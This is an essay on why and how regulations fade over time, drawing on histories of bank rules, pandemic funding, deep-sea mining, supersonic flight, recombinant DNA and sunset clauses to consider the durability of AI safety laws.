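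In 2025 and 2026 the United States cut pandemic preparedness faster than after any earlier outbreak. President Trump ordered US withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027 is about a fifth smaller than it first proposed. In March 2025 the US health department cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to states, though courts blocked part of the cancellation. That August it ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The White House pandemic preparedness office, which Congress created in 2022, was nearly empty by mid-2025. The president's 2026 budget would have ended the yearly grants to state health departments, but Congress kept them at about their previous level.

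### Four ways a rule fades

These histories contain four different kinds of decline, and opponents of a rule can use more than one at a time.

**Repeal or loosening** changes the text of the rule, as the 2018 law did. This is the most visible way for a rule to fade, so supporters can fight the change before it happens, and they know what they would need to restore.

**Loss of funds** can weaken a rule without changing its text. Congress reduced the real value of pandemic grants to states by letting them lag slightly behind inflation in most years, without having to decide that pandemics no longer mattered. In financial regulation, Dodd-Frank set up an Office of Financial Research to spot dangers building up across the financial system. Vallardes (2023) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that the government sharply cut the office's resources around 2018, separately from the new law.

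**Non-enforcement** means that the rule and its funding remain but officials stop insisting on compliance. Examples include the dropped action against Silicon Valley Bank and the handling of the international agreement that WHO's members revised after SARS. The agreement obliged every country to be able to detect and report outbreaks, but only about a fifth said they had met its requirements by the 2012 deadline, and the rest faced no penalty. Outsiders find non-enforcement the hardest kind to notice, because officials may also find fewer violations when companies are behaving better.

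**Failure to update** happens when officials faithfully apply a rule after the danger has changed. The Fed stress-tested banks for falling interest rates when rates were about to rise. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans, last revised in 2011, assumed influenza.

A rule can also become too strict as it ages. A fixed $50 billion threshold covers more banks every year as prices rise and the economy grows, which made regional banks' complaints more persuasive. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, Bowman now proposes adjusting the Fed's own thresholds for inflation and growth every five years. If Dodd-Frank had contained such a clause, Congress would have had less reason to reopen it in 2018.

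How a rule is most likely to fade depends on what happens if legislators do nothing. A statute stays in force until a majority votes to change it, so banks needed eight years and a good deal of lobbying to loosen Dodd-Frank. A budget, however, needs a new vote every year. Low public attention therefore protects statutes but puts budgets at risk, so a stall in AI progress could leave the statutes in force while the bodies that apply them run out of staff.

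### What makes a reform last

Political scientists long paid more attention to how laws pass than to what becomes of them. *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) followed six American reforms after their enactment, including airline deregulation, tax simplification and a market in pollution permits. Kelman (2008) explains in *How to sustain reforms* that all six served the general public and often went against powerful interests. Kelman had run one of them, a reform of government purchasing in the 1990s.

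Patashnik concluded that a reform lasts when it changes who has power and what they want. After Congress let airlines choose their own routes and fares in 1978, it closed the agency that had set them. Airlines built hubs and bought aircraft on the assumption that the freedom was permanent, so going back would have cost them heavily. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but left the committees that grant them untouched. Lobbyists returned to those committees, and Congress granted new breaks over the following years.

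In a 2021 interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann, Patashnik said the main conditions for a policy to last are supportive groups with a stake in it, investments that firms cannot easily undo, and weak or divided opponents. Visible benefits also help. The standard example is Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and Patashnik and Zelizer recount that President Johnson counted on the elderly to defend it. Patashnik told Grossmann that rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease are harder to sustain, however much good they do, because people cannot identify the illnesses they avoided.

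A law can survive and still lose the parts that lacked such defenders. Scheffler (2024) found that Congress and the courts removed several of the most important provisions of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health law, some before they took effect. Congress repealed a tax on expensive health plans and a board to limit Medicare's costs, among other provisions. Economists valued both, but almost no voters would have missed them.

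*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, has the best statistics on how long programmes last. It tracks all 2,059 domestic programmes that the federal government set up between 1971 and 2003, and records when Congress cut, altered or ended each one. Programmes ended more often once the party that had created them lost seats, with a spike in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In Patashnik's summary, a programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially in its first decade, and about 15% end within twenty years. Those that last ten years usually continue unchanged.

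The data come from a government catalogue of grants, loans and other assistance, so they are more relevant to testing bodies and research budgets than to rules for companies. For laws, Patashnik cites a study by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, which also found that the first decade was the riskiest. It found that later Congresses were more likely to repeal laws passed by one party alone than laws passed with votes from both.

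The forum post *How long do policy changes matter* summarises a study that gives some evidence against Patashnik's explanation. The study, mostly of US state referendums, found no sign that policies create their own support. It suggests they lasted because people stopped thinking about them. Patashnik chose reforms with organised opponents, who keep thinking about a law after the public stops. AI rules have such opponents too, so I expect his cases to be the better guide, though there are only six.

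### Which conditions AI safety rules meet

The opponents of AI safety rules are fairly divided, which meets one of Patashnik's conditions. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, while other companies and investors lobbied against it. Most of the large American developers signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models in 2025, though Meta refused. A market correction could change this. Companies that disagree about regulation while money is plentiful might find it easier to agree once they all need to cut costs.

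AI safety laws largely fail the condition about investment. Airlines could not sell their hubs without a loss, but a developer can disband its safety-plan team within weeks. Developers had mostly written such plans before any law required them. This made the laws easy to pass, but it also means that companies have built little around them. Security is a partial exception. A company that has rebuilt its computer systems to protect its models from theft will not undo that work, though it would probably have done much of it for its own reasons.

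Few groups depend on AI safety rules either. A small number of organisations earn their income by testing models, and some employees may value the whistleblower protections. But there is no group comparable to Medicare's pensioners, and the benefits of the rules are as hard to see as those of disease control.

The main laws are all less than three years old and will not turn ten until the mid-2030s, so a stall in AI progress in the next several years would come when they are most vulnerable. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are safer from a change of party than President Biden's executive order was, because Democrats dominate both states, but a future Congress could still override them with a weaker federal law.

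## What became of rules for technologies that arrived late?

Bank rules and pandemic budgets faded after the public had seen the harm they were meant to prevent. Governments have also written rules for technologies they expected within a few years, such as deep-sea mining, supersonic passenger flight and space tourism, and then waited decades for them to arrive. These cases come closest to a capability stall. Genetic engineering spread quickly, but it is also relevant because scientists adopted strict rules and the disasters they feared did not happen.

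### Deep-sea mining

Lumps of ore called nodules, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie several kilometres down on the floor of the Pacific. In the 1970s many engineers and officials expected companies to be mining them before long. The idea was so plausible that the CIA used a Howard Hughes mining venture as the cover story for a ship it built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine in 1974. In 1978 a consortium brought up about 800 tonnes of nodules in a trial. Two years later the US Congress passed a law to license American companies to mine in international waters. The law forbade commercial mining before 1988, but no company was ready to start by then.

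Most other governments wanted to share the proceeds. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declared the seabed outside national waters the common heritage of humankind and set up the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to control mining there. It also gave the ISA a mining company, the Enterprise, limited miners' metal output, and required them to share technology. The United States refused to sign, and other rich countries held back from joining. Meanwhile, metal prices fell, and mines on land could meet demand more cheaply. When the convention took effect in November 1994, there was still no seabed mining industry for it to regulate.

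By then governments had rewritten the mining chapter. The 1994 agreement dropped the production limits and the compulsory sharing of technology. Because nobody knew when mining would begin, it also let the ISA grow only as its work required:

1. The ISA began with an assembly of all members, a 36-member council, a small secretariat, a finance committee and a commission of legal and technical experts.
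2. Until the council approved a first mining plan, these bodies would concentrate on exploration contracts, environmental research, trends in metal markets and marine technology, and any rules that became necessary.
3. Existing bodies would cover for those not yet needed. The secretariat would do the Enterprise's early work, and the legal and technical commission would stand in for a planned economic commission.
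4. Once the council approved another miner's plan, it would have to consider making the Enterprise independent.

The fourth step has not happened. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), from a research institute in Potsdam, lists the Enterprise and the economic commission as still in development, and the ISA has authorised no mining. But the early steps gave a few dozen staff in Jamaica real work. The ISA adopted exploration rules for nodules in 2000 and for two other kinds of deposit by 2012. It signed its first exploration contracts in 2001 and has collected fees and yearly reports from the contractors since. When interest in mining returned, the ISA already had staff who knew the subject, at a total cost to its members of only about $10 million a year.

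The companies that wanted to mine feared that opponents would hold up the mining rules forever, so the 1994 agreement lets a member state whose company intends to apply to mine ask the council to finish the rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline, it must still consider any pending application, based on the treaty and any rules it has provisionally adopted. Lawyers disagree about whether it could refuse the application.

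Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, invoked the clause in June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Engineering News' *Pacific island of Nauru sets two-year deadline for deep-sea mining rules* described the clause as letting mining go ahead under whatever rules existed two years later.

The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with no mining rules adopted and no mining under way. The council can adopt such rules only by consensus, as RIFS had pointed out beforehand. Nauru (2023) told the council that its failure to adopt them in time was "a direct breach" of its obligations. The council had already taken the position that nobody should mine without rules. It then aimed to finish the rules in 2025, missed that date too, and will continue negotiating into 2027.

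The clause made governments work faster. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the council had a single text of all the draft rules by March 2024 and completed a second reading in July 2025. But the prospect of mining without rules probably also hardened the opposition. Hardly any government had called for a pause on deep-sea mining before Nauru acted, but 46 had by July 2026. Contractors have slowed their exploration and blame the missing rules.

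In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would bypass the ISA and apply under the American law of 1980, which it could do because the United States has never joined the convention. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, reviving an act that Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes as "largely dormant" since it passed. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration certified the company's exploration application in 2026. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced a suit accusing the agency of withholding documents from the public. The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*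 (2026). In November the government also awarded its first exploration leases for deep-sea minerals. These cover American federal waters, where the ISA has no authority (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

The ISA has struggled to respond. In January 2026 its secretary-general asked 21 contractors whether anything they were doing might break their contracts. Two of them, Nauru Ocean Resources and a company sponsored by Tonga, took the ISA to the seabed chamber of the international tribunal for the law of the sea. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that this is the chamber's first contentious case. In July the chamber told the ISA to explain its procedure to the two companies. Later that month the ISA's members all agreed that only the ISA may regulate mining in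 international waters, but could not agree to ask the tribunal for an opinion on the question.

The long wait also left a gap in other law. The 1972 treaty on dumping waste at sea excludes discharges from seabed mining because its drafters assumed that a seabed regime would deal with them (Mathlouthi 2026, *The plume carries no flag*). Legislators could make the same mistake by exempting AI from an ordinary law because they assume a special AI law will cover it.

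### Supersonic flight

In the 1960s Britain and France were building Concorde, a supersonic airliner, and the American government was paying Boeing to develop a larger rival. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, expected airlines to buy hundreds of supersonic aircraft. People on the ground hear a boom when an aircraft flies over faster than sound. In 1964 the FAA had military jets fly over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed several times a day for six months to see whether residents would get used to the booms, and about a quarter said they never could.

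Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. The FAA nevertheless banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers.

The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains why the agency banned supersonic flight over land instead of limiting its noise. Researchers could not say how loud a boom people would accept, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor. A speed limit was also easier to enforce. The FAA said in 1973 that aircraft might one day fly supersonic without a boom reaching the ground, and it kept a system of test permits so that someone could demonstrate it.

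Concorde, limited mostly to ocean crossings, retired in 2003 and had no successor. The FAA asked for information about newer supersonic designs in 1986, proposed limits on their airport noise in 1990, and withdrew the proposal in 1994 to do more research. In 2018 Congress told the agency to lead on supersonic standards. The FAA proposed airport noise limits again in 2020, but then turned to negotiating international ones. None of these steps changed the ban on supersonic flights over land.

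The FAA's ban on civil supersonic flight over land closed the routes across the United States, which would have been among the most valuable, and this gave manufacturers less reason to develop a quiet supersonic aircraft. Because no such aircraft existed, the FAA was under little pressure to change the rule. Aerion, an American firm, designed a business jet to fly slightly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, but the company ran out of money in 2021. The ban was not the only obstacle, since supersonic aircraft burn a great deal of fuel and Concorde never sold widely.

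On 10 February 2025 another American company, Boom Supersonic, flew faster than sound under a test permit without its boom reaching the ground. At a suitable height and speed, layers of the atmosphere bend the boom back upwards. That June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. A year later the agency proposed replacing it with a noise limit, which would let an operator fly faster than sound if it showed that the boom would change the air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom changed it by about 2 pounds per square foot.

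The order requires noise standards by June 2027, and the FAA does not appear to have finalized the proposal yet. Even after it does, airlines will have to wait, because the agency must still set noise limits for take-off and landing. It does not expect a manufacturer to seek approval for an aircraft based on this rule alone. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation body, does not expect to finish its own standard for booms in flight until 2031.

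The ban was easy to undo in 2026 because the FAA had recorded the danger behind it and could show that this danger no longer applied to every flight. But the agency had known since 1973 that this might happen, and the change came only after a company had a working aircraft and the president supported the company.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into bacteria, which then copied it. Some worried that, for example, a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each type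 of experiment. They also recommended starting with strict standards, changing them as the evidence changed, and meeting every year to reassess.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory security, required weakened bacteria for riskier work, and banned a few experiments outright. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. They did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them. An advisory committee met several times a year and could recommend changes to the NIH director, who could make them without a vote in Congress.

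Evidence came quickly, partly because researchers looked for it. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories could not be turned into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice in a high-security laboratory. The bacteria almost never infected the mice, although the virus itself infected them easily, according to results published in 1979. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979 and again in 1980 and 1982. By then most routine experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice.

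The historian Susan Wright gives a less flattering account in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argues that competition was a major reason the guidelines were loosened, since American scientists feared losing ground to countries with easier rules and companies wanted to sell products such as human insulin. She also thinks the experts defined the risk too narrowly, as an accident with a weakened strain. Both accounts can be partly true. Pressure to loosen the guidelines would have existed whatever the experiments had shown, but a bad result would have made it much harder to give in.

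The NIH guidelines are still in force, and local committees still review experiments under them. When doctors began trials of gene therapy in 1990, the NIH advisory committee reviewed them too. The NIH ended that review in 2019, judging that other bodies now did the job. In 2024 it added requirements to the guidelines for gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and which nobody at Asilomar had been worrying about.

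### Commercial human spaceflight

In autumn 2004 a privately built craft, SpaceShipOne, reached space twice within a week and won a $10 million prize. Richard Branson announced that his company, Virgin Galactic, would fly paying passengers by 2007. Supporters of the new industry argued that safety rules written before anyone had flown would be guesswork and might lock in a poor design. That December Congress barred the FAA until December 2012 from making rules to protect the people on board, unless a flight killed or seriously injured someone or came close to doing so. The agency could still protect people on the ground. Companies had to tell passengers in writing that the government had not certified the craft as safe.

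The bar was supposed to give the FAA eight years of flights to learn from, but by 2012 no company had flown a paying passenger under it. Congress extended it to 2015, then to 2023, and, after several short extensions, to January 2028. Congress passed the extension to 2023 about a year after a Virgin Galactic craft broke up over California on a test flight, killing the co-pilot. Blue Origin and SpaceX began regular passenger flights in 2021. Virgin Galactic flew its first paying customers in 2023, sixteen years later than Branson had forecast.

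Companies had a fair case for each extension, because they had flown few people, in craft that differed greatly, and their passengers were mostly rich volunteers who knew the risk. But Congress had set the bar to end on a fixed date, although it meant the industry to learn from flights. If the bar had ended after a set number of passenger flights, a slow industry would have got more time without going back to Congress. RAND, a research organisation, advised letting the bar lapse in 2023. The FAA has used the wait to publish voluntary guidance and set up a committee on future rules. But if a fatal accident happened before 2028, the agency would still have to write its first binding passenger rules afterwards.

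### How the designs compare

| Technology | Wait | Work done meanwhile | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea mining | 32 years since the convention took effect | Exploration contracts, research, draft rules | A working institution without finished mining rules, which the US is bypassing |
| Supersonic flight | 52 years from the ban to the order ending it | Test permits, abandoned proposals | A ban on quiet flights as well as loud ones |
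| Recombinant DNA | Under 3 years to the first big loosening | Experiments to measure the danger | Lighter rules, still in use |
| Human spaceflight | 17 years to regular passenger flights | Voluntary guidance | No binding safety rules for passengers |

The ISA was best at maintaining its capacity. It stayed small and had work that was useful whether or not mining began. A body that tests AI could do the same during a stall, since it would still have models to test and incidents to investigate. But an institution can keep its experts and still lack the authority to settle the main question. The ISA's two-year clause could make members negotiate but could not make them agree, and it did not bind a country that had never joined.

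The supersonic ban blocked a harmless return of supersonic flight because the FAA regulated speed, which is easy to measure, instead of noise, which was its actual concern. Compute thresholds carry a similar risk, because the computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The FAA's test permits helped, because without them Boom Supersonic could not have shown over American soil that the ban was too broad.

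Of the four cases, only the DNA guidelines loosened step by step as evidence of safety built up. The NIH committee's authority to change its rules does not fully explain the difference, because the FAA could also change its own rule. The committee had a regular schedule for reconsidering the rules, and thousands of laboratories wanted it to do so. Just as important, the government paid for experiments that could have shown the rules to be too strict or too weak. Drafters of capability-triggered rules for AI would need something similar, so that safeguards apply according to test results rather than a date or a change of president.

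These cases are a limited guide to AI. They are few, and historians seldom write about rules for technologies that never arrived. The biggest difference is that more than a billion people already use AI. A stall in progress would leave a large industry in place, with customers, lobbyists and regular incidents, whereas seabed mining and space tourism had almost no customers during their long waits. AI rules are therefore less likely to be forgotten. Genetic engineering is a closer comparison, because laboratories were using it widely by the late 1970s.

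Regulators would also get less warning of a rebound. A new airliner takes years to build and test in public view, and Nauru had to give two years' notice. An AI company could train a much more capable model in a few months without outsiders knowing. Evidence of safety goes out of date faster in AI than it did in biology. Laboratories kept using the same strain of *E. coli* after the experiments of the 1970s, so the findings still applied. Each new AI model may behave differently from the last, so a clean record during a stall would be weak evidence that the first model after the stall was safe.

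## Do sunset clauses help or harm?

A sunset clause ends a law or public body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. For example, the American bar on passenger-safety rules for spaceflight would have ended in 2012 if Congress had done nothing, so the companies had to ask for each extension. A review clause only requires officials or legislators to reassess a law by a set date. Drafters use both to stop rules from outliving their purpose. If legislators lost interest in AI, as they might during a capability stall, a law with a sunset clause would lapse, while a law with only a review clause would stay in force.

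### Who has to win the vote

Suppose 55 of the 100 US senators support an AI safety law and 45 want to end it. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so neither side can pass a bill to renew or repeal the law. A permanent law would therefore stay in force, but one with a sunset clause would expire even though most senators want to keep it.

The law professor Jacob Gersen observes in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. This matters because a bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages. With a sunset clause, a law's supporters have to get a renewal through all of these stages, whereas otherwise its opponents would have to get a repeal through them.

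The US Constitution bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force legislators to debate the army in public. Renewal votes under a sunset clause can add legitimacy to AI safety rules in the same way. A developer that complains in 2030 about rules based on a 2025 forecast has a weaker complaint if legislators reviewed the rules in 2029 and voted to keep them.

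Gersen also expects a short term to change how opponents behave. Few will pay lobbyists to seek a law's repeal in its second year if it will expire in the third. A short sunset may therefore give a law a quiet start, followed by a fight over renewal on a date its supporters cannot move.

### Laws made in ignorance

Roberta Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* makes the best-known case for sunset clauses. Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that legislators have to respond to a financial crisis before anyone understands what caused it. They adopt proposals that campaigners had already prepared, and the resulting laws are very hard to undo. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron scandal. One section required outside auditors to vouch for a company's internal controls. This proved expensive for small firms, and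 Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest. An expiry date would have made legislators reconsider the law once they knew more.

Romano doesn't think an expiration date is enough, because busy legislators may renew a law without examining it. She would write the criteria for judging the law into its text and have a panel of experts from outside government review it. Congress would then have to vote on the panel's recommendation by a deadline, even if a committee wanted to block it.

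John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks sunset clauses would let the financial industry defeat regulation. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve" that he traces back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. After a crash, public anger lets legislators overcome the financial industry's opposition, but the public then loses interest while the banks stay engaged. Coffee argues, following the economist Mancur Olson, that a small group with a lot at stake organises better than a large one whose members each have little at stake. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), a summary of his longer article, describes the results as hesitant implementation, weak enforcement and finally changes to the law. An expiry date a few years after the crash would fall when the public had stopped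 watching. Coffee also thinks regulators correct the worst mistakes in hasty laws without being forced to.

Romano replies that labour unions, pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby year-round, and that businesses often disagree with each other. She adds that a renewal debate in Congress is more public than rule-making inside an agency, where Coffee himself says the industry gets its way. This last reply is partly convincing. Congress loosened Dodd-Frank in 2018 even though the rule on large banks had no expiry date, so permanence slows the decline Coffee describes but does not prevent it.

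Her point about organised defenders applies less well to AI safety rules, since few groups depend on them. The summary of Coffee's article calls the prevention of systemic risk "a political orphan", because even investors may prefer easy lending. Preventing AI catastrophes has a similar problem, since most people who use AI would like it to be cheaper and better. But Romano's argument about ignorance is stronger for AI than for banking. Congress at least had Enron to study when it wrote Sarbanes-Oxley, while legislators writing rules about engineered diseases or escaped models have mostly had forecasts and test results.

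### What legislators learn between votes

Gersen argues that temporary laws could improve decisions. When legislators are unsure what to do, a second vote lets them use what they have learned since the first. The time between votes also lets fear subside. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can picture it, so they tend to overestimate new and vivid ones. He concludes that Congress should use temporary laws more often for newly recognised risks.

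He also warns that legislators may draft a law carelessly because they think of it as temporary, and that if the first version was about right, a second vote adds little except another chance for opponents to kill it. The law professor Rebecca Kysar (2011) rejects the main claim, arguing that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

The evidence from American states lies somewhere between them. In the late 1970s, 35 state legislatures passed laws to review their agencies on a schedule and close those they did not renew. Romano summarises the studies as mostly favourable, with legislators closing some agencies, though no major ones, and improving others. Several states abandoned the reviews because their part-time legislators had no time for them, but more than twenty still had some form of review when she wrote. She acknowledges that the research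 is limited and mostly qualitative.

Texas has one of the most thorough sunset systems, but it failed awkwardly in 2017. Conservative members of the state House killed a routine bill that would have kept several agencies going, including the board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor then held back another version to force a special session on other matters, including a bill on which toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call the legislature back that summer to save the medical board, even though hardly anyone wanted to close it.

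A stall in AI progress would leave legislators with lopsided evidence. After four years of flat progress, they would know what the rules had cost developers but very little about whether the same rules would work on a much more capable model.

### When the date arrives

The 2023 lapse of a US chemical-security programme shows what can happen when a safety programme misses its renewal. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security regulated plants holding chemicals that terrorists might steal or blow up. Officials screened more than 40,000 sites and classed 3,200 as high-risk. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan meeting 18 standards, which covered areas such as fences, visitor checks and incident reports. Congress had extended the programme's temporary authority four times with support from both parties, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program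 Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*.

In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) for another two years. On 26 July Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked an attempt to bring the bill up in the Senate. After the next day's session, senators left for the summer and the programme expired. Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) quotes Paul as saying that the rules burdened business and duplicated those of other agencies. Congress's auditors had found overlaps with six other federal programmes in 2021, which gave his claim of duplication some support. That was a reason to trim the programme, and a two-year extension would have left time to do it.

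The chemical companies themselves wanted to keep the rules. Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* quotes Chris Jahn of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, calling it a "unique situation" in which regulators and industry agreed.

Four months after the programme lapsed, Kelly Murray, who ran it, described the losses in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023). The lapse had ended inspections of 160 sites a month, which had found security gaps at more than a third of them, and checks of 9,000 names a month against the federal terrorist watchlist. She estimated that at least 200 more plants had since acquired dangerous chemicals, and the government no longer knew accurately where these chemicals were. Murray was campaigning for renewal, so her estimates deserve some caution, but her figures for the work that stopped are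 simple counts.

Roughly 100 inspectors stayed on at first by moving to a voluntary advice programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, quotes the president's budget for fiscal 2026, which later cited the regulatory programme's end as one reason to cut 178 posts and close the voluntary programme too.

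In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Security* that the programme was still discontinued. Only 52 people worked on chemical security in fiscal 2025, down from 214 a year earlier. Companies still cannot check their workers for links to terrorism, because only the government may use the watchlist for this. Industry representatives told GAO that they had lost long-standing contacts who knew the field. The administration was cutting the whole agency that ran the programme at the time, so the lapse is not the only cause of the staff losses. But Congress could have revived the rules in a day in 2023, and reviving them now would mean rebuilding the staff first.

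A similar failure has done less harm to a law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Since 2015, the law had protected companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they told the government or each other about a threat. It expired on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began, and Congress revived it about six weeks later in a temporary spending bill. It has depended on short extensions ever since, and the current one runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other businesses want a ten-year renewal and hope to attach it to the defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

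Paul, who now chairs the responsible Senate committee, is again holding up renewal. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he will support a long renewal only if it also forbids officials to press social-media companies to restrict speech. Many people share that concern, but it has little to do with cyberattacks, and the law's expiry date gave him a chance to bargain over it.

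Michael Daniel, who heads a group of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers and that the fight had distracted people from other cybersecurity work. He also wants to update the law for AI to cover, for example, distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The damage was probably mild because the law grants legal protection, which Congress can restore with a vote, whereas the chemical programme depended on trained inspectors and up-to-date records.

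The federal ban on assault weapons is closer to what Coffee would predict. It passed the House by two votes in 1994 and covered 19 named models, others with certain military features, and new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Its supporters accepted a ten-year limit, and gun owners' groups spent the decade organising against it. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban ended that September, although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it. Its effects were still disputed after ten years. The criminologist Christopher Koper, evaluating it for the Justice Department, concluded that any effect on gun violence had probably been small so far, partly because people could keep the millions of large magazines they already owned. The House passed a new ban in 2022,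 but the Senate did not take it up.

Terrorism risk insurance had the opposite fate. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share their losses from any large attack for three years. It renewed the scheme in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and the current term runs to the end of 2027. The scheme lapsed once, after Senator Tom Coburn blocked renewal in December 2014 over an unrelated section on licensing insurance agents. The House had voted 417 to 7 for the bill, and Congress restored the scheme within two weeks. Lenders often insist on terrorism cover for large buildings, so insurers, developers and banks all pressed for the scheme's return.

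Business wanted to renew three of these four laws, but each of the three lapsed because one senator objected. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, warned of this danger in a 1982 book on regulation. He opposed automatic expiry because a minority in Congress could destroy a programme that most members supported, by keeping the renewal in committee or preventing a vote. Romano thinks special rules limiting debate, like those for budget bills, would solve the problem. They might, but Congress did not adopt such rules for any of the four laws. Whether a lapsed law returns seems to depend on how much money somebody is losing without it. The insurance scheme came back in days, while the chemical programme has been gone for more than three years.

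### How the odds add up

A law that must be renewed repeatedly becomes less likely to survive with each renewal it needs, even if each one is likely to pass. The table compares a hypothetical group of laws that come up for renewal every four years with laws that have only a review clause, assuming each review leads to repeal 3% of the time.

| Years since passage | Sunset, 90% chance of renewal each time | Sunset, 70% chance | Review clause, 3% chance of repeal each time |
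|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% still in force | 70% | 97% |
| 8 | 81% | 49% | 94% |
| 12 | 73% | 34% | 91% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% | 89% |
| 20 | 59% | 17% | 86% |

Each figure comes from multiplying together the chances of surviving each vote, so five renewals at 90% give 0.9⁵ = 0.59. This assumes that the odds are the same every time, that one vote doesn't affect the next, and that a lapsed law never returns. The 3% is a guess, but a plausible one, since about 15% of the American programmes that Berry, Burden and Howell tracked ended within twenty years. The renewal rates are illustrative.

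A stall would lower a law's odds of surviving the votes held during it. If a law had a 90% chance at four of its five renewals and a 50% chance at the one that fell during a stall, 33% of such laws would survive for twenty years instead of 59%. With a review clause, 80% of laws would still survive if a stall raised the chance of repeal after one review from 3% to 10%. The assumptions probably make sunsets look somewhat worse than they are, because a law that has passed two or three renewals tends to acquire defenders, and some lapsed laws return.

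The table includes bad laws as well as good ones. A review clause would keep most of the useless rules along with the useful ones, as Romano complains. A sunset clause does better only if renewal votes tend to save the good laws and end the bad ones. But the chemical programme ended even though all but one of the House members who voted supported it.

### Expiry dates in AI law

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It also includes safety provisions for frontier models (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The draft has not become law.

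An expiry date on a federal override of state AI laws would favour state regulation. If Congress passed a three-year override and then did nothing, state laws would apply again, and developers would need Congress to vote again to block them. A stall in AI progress might even help the states, because Congress would have less reason to return to the subject.

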